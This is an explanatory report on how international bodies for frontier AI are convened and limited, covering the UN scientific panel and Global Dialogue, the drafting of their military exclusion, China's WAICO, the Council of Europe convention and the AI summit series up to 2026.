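# Convening an international body on frontier AI and keeping it to its mandate

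## What it means to convene a body and give it a mandate

In September 2026, more than 20 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal. Two days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would reject new structures of global AI governance, though it supports international dialogue, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework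 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The dispute is partly about whether AI needs international rules at all, but governments that want them would still have to settle who may call states together on the subject, what those invited may discuss, and how to stop the resulting body from going further than they intended.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their development. A body with "frontier AI" in its founding text therefore covers new systems whenever a company builds a stronger model, even if the text stays the same. The argument for handling frontier AI internationally is that harm crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks, Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation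 on frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A state can still influence AI abroad through its own rules. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for such bodies, describes a strategy of regulating at home and relying on the effects abroad, for example through export controls on chips or through companies that apply European Union rules outside Europe as well. That option is open mainly to states with a large market or a hold on the chip supply, and countries such as Kenya and Barbados have neither.

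### Four kinds of body

The *convener* of a body is the state, organisation or group that calls it together and issues the invitations. A convener can call together roughly four kinds of body.

A negotiating conference brings state delegates together to agree on a text, which their governments then accept or refuse. The most familiar example is the yearly meeting of the parties to the UN climate convention. An expert panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses evidence and leaves decisions to others. The IPCC's motto is "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A standing organisation has a founding treaty, a staff and a budget, and continues to exist between meetings. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution he wants to one such organisation,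 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. An informal summit or dialogue, such as the G7 and G20 meetings of large economies, has no founding treaty, and its statements are not legally binding.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* *International AI Institutions* cites a critic who doubted that the field was ready for a panel, pointing out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. The sponsors of the September appeal have not settled on what kind of body they want. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb would like a new UN agency modelled on the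 IAEA but left the form open because some people distrust the UN, while Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the talks.

A body of one kind can end up doing the work of another. *International AI Institutions* observes that a forum for political discussion can prepare the ground for negotiations on a stricter regime, and that if those negotiations stall, members can use the forum to set informal norms, which governments sometimes follow without a treaty obligation. Supporters of a standing organisation therefore have reason to start with a dialogue, which opponents have reason to watch closely.

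### Standing to convene

*Standing to convene* can mean a legal right to call the meeting under a treaty, a charter or rules of procedure. It can also mean legitimacy, where the invited parties accept the convener as a proper one for this subject. Or it can mean the practical ability to get the needed parties to attend.

The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 shows that a state can have the legal right and the practical ability to convene others but still struggle to establish its legitimacy. France had the legal right because it held the Council's presidency, which it used to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It also had the practical ability, since the United States, China and Britain all spoke, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, AP reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). To establish legitimacy, France argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical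 expertise within easier reach, which would make the subject the Council's business. Kratsios took part but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Washington accepted France as the convener of a briefing but would not accept it, or apparently anyone else, as the convener of a regulator.

A convener's standing depends on the purpose, and attendance is weak evidence of consent. Finland and Norway held no office that entitled them to summon anyone. Leaders from several continents joined them anyway, but the United States and China did not sign.

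### Scope, powers and procedure

A body's *mandate* is its task, the subjects it may address and the powers it may use. The *terms of reference* are the document that sets out the mandate, along with the body's membership, procedure and duration.

People often argue about scope when they mean powers. A body's *scope* is the subjects it may deal with. Its *powers* are what it may do about them: discuss, report, recommend, inspect, decide or bind. The AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown in November 2026 had a fairly wide scope and almost no powers. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, published before the meeting, the talks would leave out military uses of AI (a limit on scope) and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome (a limit on powers). A body could also have a narrow scope and strong powers, such as the right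 to inspect a single type of facility. The American objection is mostly about powers, since Kratsios was willing to discuss the subject but ruled out a global regulator.

The September appeal mentions three powers for the new institution: setting standards, enabling verification, and convening states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A *capability threshold* is a defined level of AI ability that triggers an agreed step when a system crosses it. The leaders specified no thresholds. Whoever defines and measures them will in effect decide when states have to meet, and so will share the role of convener.

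The procedure a body uses to reach its results can matter as much as either. The social scientist Jon Elster gives an example in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995). When the French Estates General met in 1789, control of the assembly depended on the voting rule. The nobility and clergy wanted each estate to cast one vote, which would have let them outvote the Third Estate two to one. The Third Estate wanted a vote by head, because the king had given it as many delegates as the other two estates together, and a few defectors from those estates would give it a majority.

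Three further terms describe a body that does more than its founding text says. Suppose governments set up an office to publish reports on serious AI incidents. If the office ordered a company to withdraw a model, it would be acting *ultra vires*, beyond the powers its founding text gives it. If it demanded the company's logs because it could not write a report without them, it might rely on *implied powers*, which are not in the founding text but which lawyers consider necessary for the tasks the text sets. If it began to include recommendations in its reports, and regulators came to treat them as standards, that would be *mandate drift*, a gradual change in what a body does without a formal change in its mandate. Drift is the hardest of the three to challenge because there may be no single step to object to.

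### Upstream and downstream limits

Elster sorts the limits on constitution-making assemblies by when they apply. An *upstream limit* is a restriction set before a body meets by those who convene it or send delegates to it. A *downstream limit* is a check that applies after the body has finished. Elster had ratification in mind, but *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, widens the idea to constraints from anyone involved at later stages, such as a referendum or certification by a court. The American Federal Convention of 1787 faced both kinds of limit. The Continental Congress, which convened it, told it to propose changes to the existing Articles of Confederation, and the states would have to approve the result.

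Usually one authority decides to convene a body and another chooses the delegates. Congress called the convention of 1787, but the state legislatures picked nearly all the delegates and could instruct them separately. Delaware's delegates arrived with orders to insist on equal voting power for every state. They had asked for those orders themselves, presumably because a delegate who has no authority to concede is harder to bargain down.

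Limits applied later in the process have much of their effect during drafting. Drafters who know that another body must approve their text will leave out what that body would reject.

Elster doubts how firmly any of this holds. The upstream authority typically imposes the downstream checks too, so the two are harder to separate than they look. His more serious objection is that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint". In his three main cases (the United States in 1787, France in 1789 and West Germany in 1949), the assembly mostly prevailed over the authorities that had set it up, although the Germans had to accept some of the Allies' instructions. He explains the American and French cases by arguing that people call such an assembly because the existing regime has failed, and the assembly then sees little reason to obey that regime. In later work he adds that constituent assemblies,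 once formed, believe they are omnipotent. Ginsburg and Bisarya draw a milder lesson from him, that no constitution-making process is truly unconstrained. The two readings are compatible, because an assembly always faces limits but may not obey them.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a body made up of states. A constituent assembly can claim to speak for a people and can replace the authority that called it. Delegates to an international conference answer to governments that remain in place afterwards, with their own budgets and courts and, in the American and Chinese cases, authority over companies that build frontier systems. That should make downstream limits stronger than they were in Elster's cases. A standing organisation, by contrast, has no end point at which its work can be checked, so its founders depend on limits that operate while it is running. The common devices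 for limiting a body cover all of these stages.

| Device | How it limits the body | When it acts | Where it tends to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion clause | The terms of reference name subjects that the body may not treat | Before the body meets | Subjects overlap; the same model can have civilian and military uses |
| Instructions to delegates | A government tells its delegates what to support or refuse | Before, and during if it can send new orders | Delegates disregard them |
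| Consensus rule | Any member can block a decision | During the work | It blocks useful decisions along with unwelcome ones |
| Budget control | Members grant or withhold money | During the work | The body finds other donors |
| Outside review | A court, auditor or panel checks what the body has done | During or after | Nobody with the right to complain does so |
| Sunset clause | The body or its mandate ends on a set date unless members renew it | On the set date | Renewal becomes routine |
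| Ratification | The result takes effect only for states that accept it, or once enough of them do | After the work | The body rewrites the rule for acceptance |
| Withdrawal | A member leaves | At any time, often after a notice period | The body carries on without that member |

Limits on a mandate also affect who attends. A government that fears a regulator may still attend a meeting that cannot create one. Before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that the framework Guterres wanted was neither a treaty nor a regulation. HeadTopics reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were likely to attend. There is no evidence that Gill's assurance was the reason, but a convener who wants reluctant governments to attend has an obvious reason to offer such assurances, even though they mean a weaker body.

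### Four questions, and what can answer them

The same four questions apply to a scientific panel, a treaty conference or a constitutional convention: who called it, whom the convener admitted, what was on the agenda, and what could stop it from exceeding its mandate.

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, called the Bridgetown summit. The organisers expected some 150 participants, including ministers, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The agenda covered the risk framework and poorer countries' access to AI. The meeting had no power to decide anything, so it had little mandate to exceed. At its close, Guterres still asked states for talks on a framework, which could lead to something that may have such power. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica notes in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety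 Framework* (2026), so others will have to pursue the request.

Most cases are harder and need several kinds of evidence. A founding text shows what the founders allowed and forbade. To find out whether anyone obeyed it, one has to look at how governments have behaved, and for AI bodies that record covers only a few years. Court rulings show how judges read a founding text when someone claims that an organisation has overstepped it, but many disputes over mandates never reach a judge.

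Case histories are needed because a limit can look effective without having changed anything. In 1958 the French parliament's instructions ruled out an American-style presidency, and Charles de Gaulle's constitution did not contain one, but *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* points out that he had not wanted one anyway. It is just as easy to overlook a limit that did have an effect. The need for ratification narrowed what the Federal Convention could propose in 1787, but anyone who counted only the texts that states refused would conclude that the limit had no effect. Only a detailed history can distinguish these cases, by showing what the participants wanted and what they expected others to accept.

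Histories, however, have a selection problem. Elster drew his cases from Europe and North America because, he says, he knew too little about other regions, and he found that almost all new constitutions follow a crisis. Historians probably also write more about assemblies that broke their instructions than about those that followed them. Statistical comparisons correct for some of this by including the less dramatic cases, but their measures are coarse. A dataset can record that an organisation had a sunset clause, but rarely whether its members took the date seriously. Founders may also put the tightest limits on the bodies they trust least, so tightly limited bodies could overstep more often than others even if every limit made overstepping less likely.

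## What the founding texts of today's AI bodies allow and forbid

Three recent texts set up intergovernmental bodies on AI. A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, a treaty signed in Shanghai in July 2026 founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a Council of Europe convention of 2024 provides for meetings of the states that join it. The resolution deserves the closest reading, because its successive drafts show which limits governments added.

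### The UN's scientific panel

The panel's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325 and adopted on 26 August 2025. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus behind it.

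The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them, so an AI company's employee could sit on the panel. Because members serve as individuals, a government has no formal way to instruct them, unlike Delaware, which instructed its delegates in 1787. Governments have their influence during selection, through the nominations that the Secretary-General has to consider and the Assembly's decision to appoint.

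The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one annual report, with thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It can therefore report that published tests found a model able to help a novice attack a power grid, but it has no right to run such a test, enter a laboratory or demand a company's unpublished results. It may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it can ask a company for evidence, but the company can refuse. The panel would struggle to claim inspection as an implied power, because it can summarise existing research without inspecting anything.

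The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase that echoes the IPCC's motto. A report that told governments to license large models would clearly break this rule. A report that described how licensing had affected accident rates in other industries probably would not, even if it led most readers to conclude that governments should license large models.

The panel is most likely to drift from its mandate through its thematic briefs. The resolution does not say how many briefs the panel may publish, and its wording is unclear on whether they must appear in the annual report or can be published separately. Companies release stronger models several times a year, so an annual report will often describe systems that newer ones have replaced. If the panel responded by publishing a brief after every major release, it would be running something close to an alert system, which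 the resolution does not authorize but does not clearly forbid.

Governments have few ways to intervene once the panel is at work. The panel's members elect its co-chairs, who appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear views, but the Assembly has no right to approve or amend the report. The Assembly also gave the panel no budget. The Secretary-General has to find staff within existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public. Governments that dislike the panel's work therefore have little money to withhold, and private donors could replace some of what they withhold. But with hardly any staff, the panel would struggle to take on new tasks.

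The resolution has no sunset clause. Its last paragraph provides that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The panel therefore appears to continue unless governments act. But the resolution provides for a single open call and has no provision for what happens when the members' three-year terms end, so a government that wanted the panel to lapse could argue that new appointments need a new decision.

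### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which allows companies, researchers and campaigners to attend. It lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside existing conferences. For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Participants do not have to approve the summary, so the co-chairs can produce it easily, but a government can also easily disown it.

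Its powers are to discuss, share experience and make discussion easier, but its scope is much wider. The resolution lists seven subjects, among them human rights, human oversight, open-source software and the compatibility of national approaches, and it introduces the list with "including", which allows for others. It never uses the phrase "frontier AI", but a co-chair who wanted a session on the most capable models could rely on the first item, the development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems.

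The purpose clause, by contrast, directs the discussions towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and related problems, and towards closing digital divides between and within countries. This emphasis mattered to many member states. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on capacity-building. If the Dialogue spent both of its days on frontier risks, it would stay within its scope, but these governments could fairly complain that it had neglected its purpose.

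### How the drafters tightened the military exclusion

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. That limit grew over three drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, numbered rev2, rev3 and rev4. A useful test of each draft is whether it would have let the panel publish a brief on AI that selects targets for weapons.

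In rev2, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which the Assembly had decided to create the two bodies. The draft did not limit the bodies themselves to that domain. The targeting brief would have fallen within the panel's task of assessing the "risks, and impacts" of AI. To stop it, a government would have had to argue that the panel inherited the Compact's limits, a reading the sentence allows but does not require.

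The United Nations' rev3 moved the limit to the resolution, which now "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. Under this wording, the panel would have struggled to justify the targeting brief. It might still have included a page on military uses that affected civilians, because a focus normally leaves some room for other matters and the sentence described only the resolution, not the panel's later work.

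The United Nations' rev4 closed that gap. It limited both the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and added that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Assembly adopted this wording almost unchanged. It clearly excludes the targeting brief. Read literally, "do not refer" would also exclude the single page and even a passing mention.

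The adopted wording still lets the panel cover much that matters for frontier AI, because the exclusion depends on purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Suppose the panel summarises research on how well a model finds flaws in software. Companies use that ability to repair their products, criminals to break into them, and armies to attack an enemy's networks. The panel could cover the first two uses but not the third, though the same evidence about the model's ability would apply to all three. Biological weapons raise the same difficulty, since a terrorist's use of a model is presumably not military while a state weapons programme's use is.

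The clause also has two weaknesses as a limit. First, it is in the preamble, where UN resolutions usually give background, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that contain the decisions. A lawyer could therefore argue that it guides how to read the panel's task but is not itself a prohibition. Second, the resolution names nobody to rule on whether a brief has exceeded the limit. The panel would at first have to judge that itself, and governments could object at one of the sessions with the co-chairs.

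### What else changed between the drafts

The drafters also argued over what should follow the first two Dialogues. In rev2, the review of the Global Digital Compact would have included a chapter on AI governance. In rev3, two co-facilitators would have led consultations on a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before that review. The next draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration that companies and other stakeholders could endorse. In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which feed into the review.

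Of these versions, rev3 left the most room for a stronger body, since the Assembly could have used a new resolution to create new mandates. The "common understandings" in the adopted paragraph create no mandates, but governments are still meant to agree on them, whereas in the Dialogue itself they only have to talk. This gives governments that want a stronger institution an opening, so those that want the Dialogue to stay a conversation have reason to send careful negotiators to the 2027 consultations.

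Rev2 required the Assembly to review the panel and the Dialogue but did not mention ending them. From rev3 on, the review clause no longer required a review, but it left open whether the two bodies would continue, which gave opponents a clearer opportunity to end them if a review took place.

Limits on membership became stricter overall, though not with every draft. Rev2 had no cap on nationality and only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Rev3 required disclosure and allowed at most two members of the same nationality. Rev4 replaced the nationality cap with a cap on affiliation, which would have let a country with many universities and laboratories hold a large share of the seats if its experts worked at different ones. The adopted text applies both caps, so the United States and China, where most of the leading frontier companies are based, can have no more than four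 of the 40 members between them.

### The panel that Oxford researchers had proposed

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a different design in response to the March 2025 first draft of the resolution. That draft called for an advisory committee of 40 people, whom the Assembly would elect to serve in their personal capacity, and an expert committee of 20, whom the Secretary-General would appoint. The Oxford proposal kept the expert committee, with 15 to 20 members, but replaced the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states. Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

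The council would have had final approval of the annual report. It would start from the experts' text, and any member state could add a footnote of dissent. Changing the text would take a two-thirds majority (27 votes in a council of 40), as would approving the whole report if the council could not reach consensus. Fourteen governments could therefore stop the other 26 from softening a finding, but they could also block approval of the report.

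Morse and colleagues accepted this political influence because they expected governments to publicise and use a report that they had approved. They preferred a two-thirds vote to the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report leaves little time for bargaining and the panel would have a broader scope than earlier scientific panels. They cited the governing boards of the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as precedents for a council of states above a technical body.

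The Assembly merged the two layers of the first draft into one panel of individuals and gave governments no vote on the text. It also set no voting rule for the panel, so the resolution does not settle what happens when the 40 members disagree about a finding. The panel is freer to write what it believes than it would have been under the Oxford design, which relied on a downstream limit, the council's approval. But it has fewer occasions to write, because the adopted design relies on upstream limits on who becomes a member, what the panel may discuss and how much it may do.

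The second difference is large. Each Oxford working group would have published twice a year and could have issued special reports on urgent topics. The group on capabilities and risks might also have suggested thresholds for judging them, which is close to one of the tasks that the leaders' appeal of September 2026 gives to a new institution. The first draft of the resolution left room for this. It called for assessments of "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and for timely outputs "including one annual report". By rev2, the word "capabilities" was gone and the outputs amounted to one annual report with its briefs, so what had been a minimum was now closer to a maximum. The panel can presumably still discuss capabilities as a source of risk, but setting its own thresholds would invite the objection that it had become prescriptive.

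The two designs also treat companies differently. Morse and colleagues would have barred people with current ties to industry or government from the expert committee. Companies would have had a separate advisory council and up to three seats in each working group. The resolution relies instead on disclosure and the cap on affiliation, so an expert from a frontier company can sit on the panel. This brings in knowledge that outsiders lack, but also brings the company's interests closer to the drafting.

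### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is meant to be a standing organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several Central Asian states. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 at a ceremony that the UN Secretary-General attended.

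China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It says the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC lists more concrete functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, adds that members would coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects.

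These statements of purpose do not specify the organisation's powers. "Harmonising technical standards" could mean publishing guidance that members can ignore, or adopting rules they must apply. The difference would matter a great deal to companies selling AI systems in member states.

Клерк.ру reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but the official accounts of it are thin. The Chinese ministry's statement does not describe WAICO's organs, its voting rule, its budget, or any right to inspect or to bind members. It also mentions neither an exclusion for military AI nor a way to leave. Public statements give reasonably good answers to two of the four questions, who called the body and whom the convener admitted. They omit the clauses that determine what could stop WAICO from exceeding its mandate, so any claim about whether China has a veto would be a guess.

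Membership has grown quickly. The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). None were G7 or EU countries, according to the Business Times opinion article *Waico*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

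A signature does not usually bind a state to a treaty that it still has to ratify or accept, so a "founding member" may not yet be bound by the agreement. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026 (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and described the organisation as still under preparation (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). He added that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, a more modest programme than "global governance". Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Вести.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). China is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and records who has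 joined it.

The agreement's date of entry into force is uncertain. Клерк.ру gives it as 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement, and may have confused the two. The agreement's clause on entry into force would settle this by stating how many acceptances the agreement needs.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, first set duties for governments and then added a body to follow them up. Its member states negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law with the EU and several non-European countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the EU, Britain and the United States all signed it. The preamble, in both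 the English version and the Greek (*Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*), expresses a wish to extend cooperation to other states "that share the same values". A state that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation to join. The convention is thus more openly selective about its members than the UN resolution, and it leaves out China.

The convention excludes national defence entirely. Each state decides whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. A government could apply it to its intelligence service's use of AI, but other parties could not require it to.

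A third exclusion, which bears more directly on frontier AI, leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in its own laboratory would therefore mostly fall outside the convention until it releases the model or tests it in a way that could affect people. Many of the risks that worried the leaders who signed the September appeal could arise before then.

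The convention's rules for private companies are another compromise. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, a state must address the risks, but it may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do. Two parties can therefore treat the same company differently and both comply.

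Every state that has joined the convention has a seat in its follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments, exchange information and help to settle disputes. States report to it within two years of joining and at intervals after that. It cannot inspect a company or fine a government, and national bodies supervise compliance at home. Over the years, however, its recommendations on what "appropriate measures" means could narrow the freedom that states kept when they signed.

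None of this binds a state that has only signed. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It opened for signature in September 2024 and a year later had fewer than five ratifications.

### The texts side by side

The UN drafts show that somebody wanted the military exclusion to cover the panel's activities and that nobody blocked the change, but not which government asked for it or what it gave in return. Gaps are harder to interpret. The missing voting rule for the panel may mean that governments trusted its members to work one out, or that the negotiators ran out of time.

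The table compares the bodies only by their founding texts. The resolution forbids the panel to refer to military AI, but how literally its members take this will be clear only from the panel's reports and governments' reactions to them. Reading the full WAICO agreement would show whether China has extra votes, but not how much influence it gains as initiator, host and depositary.

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
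|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | General Assembly | General Assembly, whose president appoints the co-chairs | China | Council of Europe |
| Instrument | Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Treaty signed on 16 July 2026 | Treaty opened for signature in 2024 |
| Membership | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Governments and other stakeholders | 38 founding members by November 2026, few of them known to have ratified or accepted | States that ratify, and the EU if it does; some need an invitation |
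| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | AI governance, with an emphasis on development | AI cooperation and governance, including standards and access | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Exclusions | Military AI | Military AI | None mentioned in the Chinese ministry's account | National defence; national security if a state so chooses; most research before release |
| Powers | One annual report with thematic briefs; no recommendations | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary; later consultations on common understandings | Not described in the Chinese ministry's account | Binding duties for states; the Conference of the Parties can recommend |
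| End date | None; the Assembly may reconsider from September 2027 | None; the Assembly may reconsider from September 2027 | None mentioned in the Chinese ministry's account | None; a state can withdraw |

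## How governments have convened and contested AI bodies since 2023

### Summits without a mandate

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed, and Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in 2027. No treaty or resolution governs the series. It has no secretariat and no list of members, so each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

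Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to Bletchley over objections from members of his own party. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain reserved part of the second day for a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China. That group agreed on testing models before release.

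South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit together. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. China's government attended the ministers' session but, unlike the United States, did not sign its statement. In Paris, China signed the declaration and the United States refused, although the text was not binding and, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. Britain, which had started the summit series, did not sign either.

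The summits' titles show how the emphasis moved. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". CSIS sees a shift in the Paris declaration towards spreading the benefits of AI widely. Governments may still have been worried about safety, but a wide agenda attracts more of them than a narrow one, and most have no frontier company to supervise. Nobody had given the series a mandate, so governments that wanted it to stay on frontier risk could not complain that Paris had exceeded one.

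### The safety institutes and their new names

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. In Seoul, several governments agreed to link such institutes. In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network that did not include China.

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network has since dropped it too and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

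CAISI's new name is weak evidence that its work has changed. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump's June 2026 executive order may matter more than the name change. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether the scheme will use CAISI's evaluations.

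The British institute's role has grown. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release of 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss before the G20 summit in Miami that month. Each institute takes its instructions from its own government. The network can coordinate joint tests, but it cannot hold members to its founding purpose.

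### The vote that appointed the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel without a vote in August 2025, after what CSIS describes as many months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. Agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* that 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

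Lauren Lovelace, an adviser at the US mission, called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. Her objection resembles an ultra vires claim, but against the UN as a whole, because the panel had not yet done anything. It is weakened by the fact that the United States had not broken the consensus six months earlier, when the Assembly decided what the panel would do. Lovelace also objected that the selection had been opaque and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI. Guterres replied that his 40 nominees came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had reviewed. The field was large and the review serious, but every reviewer belonged to the UN system, so the process is unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the UN.

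The American vote could not stop the appointments, because no state has a veto in the Assembly, but it may still limit what the panel can learn. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel estimated in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel cannot demand evidence, so it needs the goodwill of American companies and would benefit from that of their government.

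### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members had a seat, together with companies, researchers and campaigners. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

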